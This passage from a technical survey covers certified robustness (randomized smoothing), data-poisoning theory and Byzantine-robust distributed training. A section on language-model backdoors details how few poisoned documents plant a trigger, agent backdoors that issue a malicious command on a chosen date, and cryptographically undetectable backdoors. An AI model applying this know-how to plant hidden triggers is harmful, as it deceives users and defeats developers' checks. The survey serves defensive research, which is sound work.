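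Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian, so the boundary lies at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q)$ from $x$. Moving the centre towards it by $\|\delta\|_2$ leaves class $a$ with probability

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which exceeds 1/2 exactly when $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q)$. In the example, a change of length 1 can lower the probability from 99% to 63%, but no further.

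A network with this flat boundary changes its answer just beyond the radius, so nobody can prove a larger radius from $q$ alone. The same formula holds for more than two classes because the other classes together have probability $1-q$. The result also fits the earlier account of Lipschitz constants, because $\Phi^{-1}(q)$, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, however steep the original network is.

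The theorem holds for any network, but the radius is useful only if the network recognises noisy images. With $\sigma=0.5$, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, or 24 times the radius of 1.16. Developers therefore usually train the network on noisy images. More noise gives a larger radius for the same $q$, but it also hides more of the image. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With $\sigma=1$, they reached 44% ordinary accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at radius 3.

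### Estimating the probability by sampling

Nobody can compute $q$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen's team estimated it as follows:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it gives that class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on $q$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the class and the radius computed from the bound. Otherwise, abstain.

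Step 2 uses new copies because reusing those from step 1 would give too high an estimate for a class that came first partly by luck. The 0.1% failure probability applies to each image separately, so in a test on 10,000 images, up to ten certificates on average could have too large a radius.

The number of samples also limits the radius. If all $N$ samples agree, $q$ may still be slightly below 1. The chance of $N$ agreeing samples is $q^N$, so the lower bound is the value at which this chance equals 0.001, or $0.001^{1/N}$. For $N=100{,}000$ it is 0.99993, and $\Phi^{-1}$ of this number is 3.81. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed $3.81\sigma$, even for a network that gives every input the same answer and so withstands any change. Additional samples raise the limit slowly:

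| Agreeing samples | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | $4.35\sigma$ |

The certificate applies to the ideal classifier $g$, but a system in use has to estimate $g$'s answer from samples, and it abstains if no class is clearly ahead. Cohen's ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples per prediction, and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change $g$'s answer, but may be able to make two classes so nearly tied that the system usually abstains.

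### Why the guarantee shrinks for ℓ∞ changes

An ℓ∞ change of size $r$ can have a Euclidean length of $r\sqrt d$, so an ℓ2 radius of $R$ covers ℓ∞ changes only up to $R/\sqrt d$. For $R=1.16$, this limit is 5.4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.8/255 on ImageNet, where a 224 by 224 colour image has $d=150{,}528$. Covering ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on ImageNet would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 samples agreed, $\sigma$ would have to be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the range of a pixel value.

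Other kinds of noise can do better for some norms. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) found that noise drawn uniformly from a cube works best against ℓ1 changes, whose size is the sum of the changes in all coordinates. On ImageNet, this noise raised certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 1 from 40% to 49%. Three papers from 2020, each under different assumptions, prove that no noise can remove the factor $\sqrt d$ for ℓ∞ changes.

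Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that the noise is independent in each coordinate, with the same symmetric continuous distribution. They consider a network that adds up all coordinates and compares the sum with a threshold. The noise in this sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt d$, but an adversary can shift the sum by $rd$. A change of order $\sigma/\sqrt d$ per coordinate is therefore enough to alter the answer. For two classes, their bound on the certified ℓ∞ radius is

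$$r\le\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2d(1-q)}}.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $q=0.99$, this bound is 2.3/255 for ImageNet, about three times the radius that Gaussian noise certifies. For CIFAR-10 it is 16/255, so the theorem does not rule out certificates for the usual radius of 8/255. Uniform noise from a cube is the best choice for ℓ1, but with the same standard deviation it cannot certify an ℓ∞ radius above 0.15/255 on CIFAR-10.

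Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow the noise in different coordinates to be dependent. They require it to protect every possible network against ℓ∞ changes of size $r$ whenever the winning class leads the next by more than $\gamma$ in probability. The noise and a shifted copy of it must then be hard to tell apart, because a network that could do so would break the guarantee. Since an ℓ∞ change can be long in many perpendicular directions at once, the noise has to spread widely in all of them. Its average variance per coordinate must be at least

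$$\frac{r^2d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2}.$$

For $r=8/255$ and $\gamma=0.5$, this requires a standard deviation of about 0.6 on ImageNet but only 0.09 on CIFAR-10. Blum and colleagues conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing the ℓ2 radius by $\sqrt d$ is almost the best possible method.

The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies even when the noise distribution varies from input to input. It assumes two conditions. For every network, a class with a probability slightly above 1/2 must keep a probability of at least 1/2 under every change to the input of size up to $r$. Some network must also be able to distinguish any two inputs at least 1 apart after the noise is added. Under these conditions, $r$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$ for ℓ∞ changes and of constant order for ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. Yang and colleagues call the second condition very mild, but in the ℓ∞ norm it covers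 two images that differ in a single pixel, which an image classifier doesn't need to tell apart.

This matters because larger images can tolerate more noise, as Cohen's team pointed out. Suppose we replace every pixel by a block of $b\times b$ identical pixels. Averaging over each block divides the noise by $b$, so a network can handle noise $b$ times as large. Such noise can hide any single pixel without hiding the picture. The ℓ2 radius and $\sqrt d$ both grow by a factor of $b$, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. High dimension alone therefore does not make smoothing fail. Similarly, enlarging MNIST digits did not make them more fragile in the experiments of Shafahi and colleagues.

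ImageNet photographs differ from enlarged small pictures, though. Researchers typically use the same noise levels on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, with $\sigma$ between 0.25 and 1. Accuracy already drops considerably at $\sigma = 1$, and certifying ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 requires $\sigma = 3.2$.

### Using more than one probability

The three results apply to certificates that use only the class probabilities under the smoothing noise. Such a certificate must hold for the worst network with those probabilities, and a real network may be much more stable than that worst case. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the limits come from how little information these certificates use about the network.

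Their analysis uses noise drawn uniformly from a ball. In 1,000 dimensions, shifting a ball of radius 1 by only 0.1 leaves about 11% of its volume inside the original ball. Even if the network gives the same answer everywhere, the certificate is computed as if it gave the other answer at every point outside the original ball. It therefore guarantees a probability of only about 0.11 when the true probability is 1. Gaussian noise avoids this extreme case because it covers the whole space, but its certificate also doesn't account for how the decision boundary curves.

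Ettedgui and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the probability of the correct class rose when they made the ball slightly larger. They proved that the usual certificate is not the best possible one for such images.

Their remedy is to query the network under several noise distributions to compute a certificate but use only one for predictions, so accuracy stays the same. The probability measured under each additional distribution rules out some networks, so the certificate can only improve. With enough distributions, it comes as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true worst case. However, the proof divides the input space into a fine grid and uses a separate noise distribution for each cell. With just two cells per coordinate, CIFAR-10 would need about $10^{925}$ noise distributions.

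Prior knowledge can drastically reduce the number of noise distributions needed. If the decision boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at the input, two are enough. But nobody has such knowledge about a trained image classifier, and Ettedgui's team did not implement a working certificate. Yang's team cites an earlier method by Dvijotham and colleagues that uses more information about the network, but it is 100 times slower than the usual one. The impossibility results can therefore be avoided in theory, but there is not yet a practical way to do so for large images.

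### Removing the noise before classification

Because the theorem assumes nothing about $f$, the network can include a step that removes the noise. Salman and colleagues trained special denoisers for this purpose and placed them in front of ordinary classifiers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used existing diffusion models instead. These are image generators that learn to recover an image $x$ from a mixture

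$$\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta_0,$$

where $\eta_0$ is standard Gaussian noise and a smaller $\alpha$ means a noisier image. Multiplying $x+\eta$ by $\sqrt\alpha$ gives exactly such a mixture if $(1-\alpha)/\alpha=\sigma^2$. The program therefore picks the matching $\alpha$, rescales the noisy image, runs the diffusion model on it once, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

Generating a picture from pure noise takes hundreds of denoising steps, but here a single step was more accurate and took less computation. Carlini and colleagues suggest this is because each further step adds new noise and can destroy information about the original image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise reports that additional steps make the predictions more variable.

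The next table gives certified accuracies that Carlini's team measured or collected from earlier papers. Each figure is the best result across the noise levels tried, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a column.

| Data and ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best method before denoising with diffusion | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49.0% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
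| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37.0% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 29.0% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19.0% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12.0% | 23.4% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61.0% | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43.0% | 63.4% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 32.0% | 52.4% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22.0% | 39.8% | 35.5% |

Diffusion denoising helps most at small radii. The paper claims the best ImageNet results up to radius 2, but its own figures show an earlier method slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2. Model size and extra training data probably account for part of the gain, since the ImageNet system combines a 552-million-parameter denoiser with a 305-million-parameter classifier. Its certified accuracy at radius 1 is 54.3%, still far above the 22.4% of the largest LipNeXt, whose certificates are deterministic and take one run of the network. Even an ImageNet certificate at ℓ2 radius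 3 covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 2/255.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that the diffusion models in this design misestimate the noise they remove, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to withstand these errors significantly raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports the best results among the methods it compared, with 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5, but both figures are lower than those in the last two columns of the table.

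### The computation behind each answer

Each of Cohen's certificates took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on a single graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes over 1,500 processor-hours. Carlini's CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy images per second, so a certificate from 100,000 samples takes about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images takes two weeks on one processor.

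For ImageNet, Carlini's team used only 10,000 samples and reported a delay of 1.5 seconds per image when processing images in batches of 32. A certificate takes about eight minutes if that figure is the time for a whole batch, or more than four hours if it is the time for each noisy copy.

A prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 samples, Cohen's ImageNet classifier needed 0.15 seconds, though it abstained more often. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider smoothing too slow for real-time use because each prediction takes hundreds to thousands of runs.

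They propose detecting and rejecting adversarial inputs instead, which they report is 9 to 20 times faster on ImageNet. But for ordinary networks, their method relies on an estimated Lipschitz constant, and the proof covers only some inputs. On one CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected all the adversarial examples tested, but the proof covered only 62 to 82% of them. False alarms can be frequent. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of unaltered images, or 32.2% when the network had been adversarially trained.

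Using fewer samples reduces the computation smoothing requires, but also the largest radius it can certify. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier. Its ImageNet experiments used 64 by 64 pixel images because no suitable diffusion model existed for 256 by 256. To limit computation, they also used only 1,000 samples per image, a number that would limit the radius to $2.46\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence.

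*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network near the input, and reports certification almost ten times as fast. It also reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. These radii are guarantees only if the calculation also accounts for the approximation's error, because a linear approximation does not by itself bound the network's behavior.

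## Corrupted training data

A robustness certificate describes a network that is already trained, so it does not protect against an adversary who tampered with the training examples and taught the network wrong answers. In a poisoning attack, the adversary controls a fraction $\eta$ of the $n$ training examples and can usually give them any inputs and labels. The adversary may aim to raise the overall error, change the answer on one chosen input, or plant a backdoor that a hidden trigger activates. These aims require very different amounts of poisoned data.

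### Two rules that produce the same data

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied the first aim. In their model, each example falls under the adversary's control with probability $\eta$, and the adversary cannot choose which ones. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

however many examples and however much time it has.

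The proof needs two inputs, A and B, and two labelling rules that agree on A but differ on B. Suppose B makes up a share $q$ of the clean examples and A makes up the rest. The adversary turns every example under their control into B with the wrong label. Correctly labelled examples of B then make up a share $(1-\eta)q$ of the training data, and wrongly labelled examples of B make up a share $\eta$. These shares are equal when $q=\eta/(1-\eta)$.

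For $\eta=1\%$, $q$ is 1/99, or about 1.01%. Out of 10,000 training examples, the adversary controls about 100. About 100 of the other 9,900 show B with its true label, and the adversary's 100 show B with the opposite label. The data would look the same if the other rule were the true one. For at least one of the two rules, the learner therefore gets B wrong at least half the time, and when it does, its error is about 1.01%. More data does not help, because both counts grow at the same rate.

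With unlimited time and enough data, a learner can match this limit for any class of finite VC dimension that contains the true rule. It does so by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The true rule disagrees with at most about a fraction $\eta$ of the training set, while a rule with error $e$ disagrees with about a fraction $(1-\eta)e$ of it, counting only clean examples. A rule whose error is clearly above $\eta/(1-\eta)$ therefore disagrees with more examples than the true rule does, so the learner won't pick it.

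An adversary who can choose which examples to corrupt does about twice as much damage. If B makes up 2% of the data, the adversary can relabel half of B's examples, which again leaves the learner with equal evidence for both rules. A wrong guess then produces 2% error. In both cases, the unavoidable damage is roughly proportional to $\eta$ and does not depend on the complexity of the class of rules.

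### Attacking one chosen input

An adversary who knows which input the network will face can direct all of the corruption at that input. Suppose 20 rare inputs each make up just under 1% of the data, and their labels are unrelated to one another. With $\eta=1\%$ and a large training set, the adversary can replace every example of any one of them. The learner then has to guess that input's label and is wrong half the time on average. Rare inputs come up almost 20% of the time, and the adversary can do this for whichever one does, so the error is about 10%. An adversary who has to act before knowing the input can do this for only one of the 20, which causes an error of about 0.5%.

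Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that this example is typical of the worst case. They count an input as lost if some replacement of up to $\eta n$ training examples makes the learner misclassify it. When the class contains a perfect classifier, the lowest share of lost inputs that a learner can guarantee is of order

$$\eta v,$$

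where $v$ is the VC dimension. The lower bound applies to nearly every class, although their proof does not push it above 1%.

Their learner splits the data into about $7\eta n$ groups, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. With 50,000 examples and $\eta=0.1\%$, the adversary can replace 50 examples, and the learner forms 350 groups of about 143. The adversary can corrupt at most 50 groups but needs 175 wrong votes, so at least 125 classifiers must have been wrong about the input without any poisoning. The share of inputs where this happens is at most $350/125=2.8$ times the classifiers' average error. With a suitable learning method, this average is at most about $v/143$, so the share of lost inputs is at most about $0.02v$, or $20\eta v$. For $v=10$ this bound is 20%, but at $\eta=1\%$ it rises to 200% and guarantees nothing. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise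 the constants and describe the gap between the upper and lower bounds as large.

### Replacing examples without changing any label

Checking training labels does not rule out such attacks. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that an adversary can make a learner fail on a chosen input by replacing some training examples with correctly labelled ones. They apply their concentration inequality for inputs with independent coordinates, treating each training example as a coordinate. If a learner gets an input wrong for a share $\mu$ of random training sets of $n$ examples, then for all but a share $e^{-b^2/n}/\mu$ of training sets, replacing at most $b$ examples can make it fail on that input.

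For $n=50{,}000$ and $\mu=1\%$, replacing 679 examples, or 1.4% of the data, is enough for 99% of training sets. For a million examples, about 3,000 replacements, or 0.3%, are enough. The number of replacements grows like $\sqrt n$, so the fraction shrinks as the training set grows.

The theorem assumes a powerful adversary who knows the learning algorithm, sees the entire training set before acting, may replace any example in it, and has unlimited time to find the right replacements. The proof requires independent examples, so it does not apply to documents copied and quoted across the web. The learner must also already fail on the chosen input with a probability that is not too small. The result is compatible with the upper bound of Hanneke and colleagues because a stable learner such as their vote has a far smaller chance than this of failing on most inputs, and about $\sqrt n$ replacements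 are not enough to make it fail on them.

The same reasoning applies when no classifier in the class is perfect. Suppose a single input has the label "yes" with probability $p$ and "no" otherwise. At some value of $p$, a deterministic learner that responds to its data answers "yes" on about half of training sets. By concentration, an adversary can then force either answer on almost every training set by replacing about $\sqrt n$ examples. An adversary who knows the true label forces the wrong answer, so the error is close to 100%, although the best fixed answer is wrong at most 50% of the time. Hanneke and colleagues used a similar argument to prove that no deterministic learner can guarantee less than twice the error of the best classifier in the class. Their voting method guarantees an error of at most a constant multiple of the best classifier's, plus a term of order $\eta v$.

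### A certificate from separate training sets

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used voting to certify individual predictions of neural networks:

1. Compute a number from each training example's content and use it to assign the example to one of $k$ groups.
2. Train one network on each group, with fixed random seeds and a fixed order, so that the same group always produces the same network.
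3. Run all $k$ networks on the new input and return the class with the most votes.
4. Halve the lead over the second class. The answer survives that many added or removed training examples, up to the treatment of ties.

The certificate holds because each training example belongs to one group and can affect only one network. Changing one vote shrinks the lead by at most 2. Suppose 250 networks vote on an image, with 150 for "cat", 80 for "dog" and 20 for other classes. After 34 changed votes, the count is at worst 116 to 114. One more change can produce a tie at 115, so the certificate covers 35 training examples if ties go to "cat" and 34 otherwise.

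Replacing an example counts as one removal and one addition, and the new example may fall into a different group, so the certificate covers only 17 replacements. If the groups depend on an example's position in the dataset instead of its content, a replacement affects only one group, and the same vote survives at least 34 replacements. Hanneke and colleagues proved a certificate of this kind for votes between two classes.

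The certificate holds whatever the poisoned examples look like. It also covers backdoors, because it applies to every input, including those that contain a trigger.

The drawback is that each network trains on only a small part of the data, about 200 images for CIFAR-10 with 250 groups. Levine and Feizi's vote was about 70% accurate on CIFAR-10 with 50 groups and about 56% accurate with 250. With 50 groups, they certified half of the test images against nine examples added to a training set of 50,000. On MNIST, which is easier to learn from few examples, they certified half of the test images against more than 500 added examples.

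Wang, Levine and Feizi's *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires $m$ clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of $n/m$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $n$. If a task required 1,000 clean images, for instance, a training set of 50,000 could tolerate at most on the order of 50 poisoned ones.

The conjecture agrees with the targeted-poisoning bound. In the worst case, a learner needs about $v/\varepsilon$ examples to reach error $\varepsilon$, so the conjecture allows about $\varepsilon n/v$ poisoned examples. Setting this equal to $\eta n$ gives $\varepsilon=\eta v$, the bound that Hanneke and colleagues proved up to a constant. For particular kinds of data, Wang and colleagues verified the conjecture only in several simple cases. If it is true in general, voting over separate groups is already close to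 optimal, and stronger defences require networks that learn from fewer examples. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, better data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image) doubled the certified number of poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 without lowering accuracy.

### Backdoors in language models

Language models train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers long measured the threat by the share of text an adversary controls, often 0.1%, which is an enormous amount for a large model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations reported that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

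"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Every size had runs with 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents had three runs. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor counted as working if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

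The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was no harder to poison than the others, and charts that Anthropic published show that the 250 documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model. The final results are consistent with any threshold between 100 and 250 documents.

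This is consistent with the limits that depend on $\eta$. Those limits concern inputs that the clean data cover, where correct examples counteract the adversary's. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so the poisoned ones are the model's only evidence about what follows it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text in their training data.

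The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. Exceeding an 80% success rate took 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. According to a formula fitted to these results, a hundredfold increase in data raises the required number by only about a sixth, though the researchers caution that other formulas fit almost as well.

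Later training can weaken a backdoor. Training the German-switching model on 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate. A similar procedure brought the rate close to zero in a model with 6.9 billion parameters that had acquired the backdoor in pretraining. Because this remedy trains directly against the unwanted behaviour, the developer must know what that behaviour is.

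### Does the number stay constant for harder attacks?

Making a model write gibberish is a simple goal, and Anthropic left open whether more harmful behaviours would need more documents. Two 2026 studies tested agents, which are models that run commands on a computer.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model in 161 runs to add a malicious command when the system date reached a chosen year. A run counted as successful if the command appeared in at least 90% of triggered cases. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data did not predict success. But the number of clean examples varied only from 795 to 3,181, so the study provides little evidence about training sets thousands of times larger than the poison.

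The backdoor was more likely to stay hidden when the training data had at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. In that case, 31 of 36 successful runs produced a model that issued the command in at most 2% of cases without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Chance also affected the success rate near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

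Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then turned the models into agents through three stages of clean training. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that a certain trigger calls for a certain command. With 0.1% of 100 billion tokens poisoned, the attack succeeded on more requests as models grew. It counted as successful on a request if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

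| Parameters | Trigger: a file path containing a company's name | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

On a single attempt, the largest model produced the command in 50.9% of cases with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string.

With 250 documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs, so the number from the 2025 study does not hold for this attack. The comparison is inexact because these documents were only about 200 tokens long, compared with 1,680 in the earlier study. It is also unclear whether the number of documents this attack needs stays constant as models grow. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. Hu and colleagues ran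 each of these settings only once, and results varied widely across their repeated runs at the 0.1% rate.

There is therefore good evidence that simple backdoors require a near-constant number of poisoned samples in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but little evidence that the same holds for complex behaviours that have to survive later training.

If 250 poisoned documents can each fall into a different group, an answer chosen by voting over separate groups is guaranteed only if it leads by more than 500 votes. This defence would therefore require training more than 500 separate language models.

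### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved that certain backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test. Their adversary is more powerful than a poisoner because it trains the network and delivers it to a customer.

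Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which Garg and colleagues used to protect a classifier. The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, and changes the classifier's answer if it is. In a CIFAR-10 image, for example, a 512-bit signature fits into the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 colour values, so the attacker changes no value by more than 1/255. Anyone with the secret signing key can change the classifier's answer on any image this way. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would require forging a signature.

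This guarantee assumes only that one-way functions exist, but it applies only to customers who can query the classifier without looking inside it. Someone who reads the network's weights might notice the component that checks signatures.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a model whose first layer computes cosines of random weighted sums and stays fixed while the last layer is trained. An honest trainer draws the first-layer weights from a Gaussian distribution, but the malicious trainer draws them from one that only looks Gaussian and has a secret direction. Moving any input along this direction by a fixed amount shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of each feature and therefore the network's answer. The trainer then fits the last layer honestly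 on clean data.

Telling the two weight distributions apart is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard because a fast algorithm for it would also solve lattice problems that researchers have failed to solve efficiently despite decades of attempts. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for networks with one layer of random ReLU neurons, assuming that it is hard to find a sparse pattern in noisy data. Neither construction covers deep networks in which every layer is trained.

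The second construction also limits robustness certificates. A correct certifier can never certify a backdoored network against changes as large as the one that activates the backdoor. If a fast certifier regularly certified the honest networks against changes of that size, it could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the hardness assumption rules out. No fast method can therefore routinely prove from the weights that an honest network of this type is robust to such changes, even if it is.

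## Byzantine machines in distributed training

A Byzantine machine can send the server any vector in place of its gradient, whereas a poisoner can influence training only through the examples. Suppose $m$ machines take part in training and $q$ of them are Byzantine. At each step, honest machine $i$ sends the gradient $g_i$, a list of $p$ numbers, for the current parameters $\theta$. The Byzantine machines may choose their vectors together after seeing all the honest gradients. The server that combines the $m$ vectors is reliable, but it doesn't know which machines are Byzantine.

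### One machine controls any average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine machine can dictate the result of any weighted sum $\sum_i\lambda_ig_i$ with nonzero weights. To make the server compute a vector $u$, machine $m$ sends

$$g_m=\frac1{\lambda_m}\Big(u-\sum_{i<m}\lambda_ig_i\Big).$$

The other terms then cancel and leave exactly $u$. As with Byzantine neurons, one component without a cap is enough.

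Suppose five machines train a network with one parameter. Four honest machines send gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a Byzantine one sends 1000, which makes the average 200.8. Sending the less conspicuous value −9 would make the average −1 and reverse the direction of the step. The median is 1.0 whatever the Byzantine machine sends.

### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

With more than one parameter, there is no single way to order the gradients. Blanchard and colleagues considered choosing the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two Byzantine machines can defeat this rule. If one sends 1000 and the other sends 200.8, the average of these two and the four honest values is 200.8. The average minimises the total squared distance, so the server chooses 200.8.

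Krum scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its $m-q-2$ nearest neighbours and returns the gradient with the lowest score. In the example with five machines, each gradient has two such neighbours. The scores are 0.02 for the gradients 0.9 and 1.1, 0.01 for each gradient of 1.0, and about 2 million for 1000, so Krum returns 1.0.

Krum's guarantee requires $2q+2<m$ and independent honest gradients that equal the true gradient $g$ on average. If the typical length of their noise is $s$, Krum's average output points less than 90 degrees away from $g$ as long as $\eta s<\|g\|_2$, where $\eta$ depends on $m$ and $q$. For 20 machines with four Byzantine ones, $\eta$ is about 9.5, so the noise must be shorter than about a tenth of the gradient. Larger batches reduce the noise, but a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many examples. The condition also fails near a minimum,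 where $g$ shrinks to zero.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the $m$ values in each coordinate. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. In the example, discarding one value at each end gives 1.03.

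Suppose each machine holds $k$ examples from the same distribution, and the expected loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward at no less than some fixed rate in every direction. Leaving out logarithms and the dependence on $p$, the trimmed mean learns the parameters with an error of order

$$\frac{q}{m\sqrt k}+\frac1{\sqrt{mk}},$$

and no algorithm can do better. The median has an additional error of order $1/k$. With 100 machines and 10,000 examples on each, both terms in the formula equal 0.001 when ten machines are Byzantine. Adding machines shrinks only the second term if the Byzantine share stays the same.

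### One number for comparing rules

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) compares rules by a robustness coefficient $\kappa$. This is the smallest number such that, for every set of $m-q$ vectors, the squared distance from the rule's output to the set's average is at most $\kappa$ times the set's variance. The definition covers every such set because any of them could have come from the honest machines.

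No rule has a coefficient below $q/(m-2q)$. To see why, take $m=20$ and $q=4$, and suppose 16 machines send 0 and four send 1. The 16 zeros could be the honest gradients, and they have no variance, so the rule must return 0. But the honest machines could also be the four ones and twelve of the zeros. Their average is 0.25 and their variance is 0.1875, so the ratio of squared error to variance is $0.0625/0.1875=1/3$.

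Developers often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the gradients with the lowest Krum scores. Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove that it is robust. For 20 machines with four Byzantine ones, they bound $\kappa$ between 1.3 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum with 16 gradients. MultiKrum has the better guarantee, but the ranges overlap, so the bounds don't prove that it is more robust in this case.

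### Errors that hide in many dimensions

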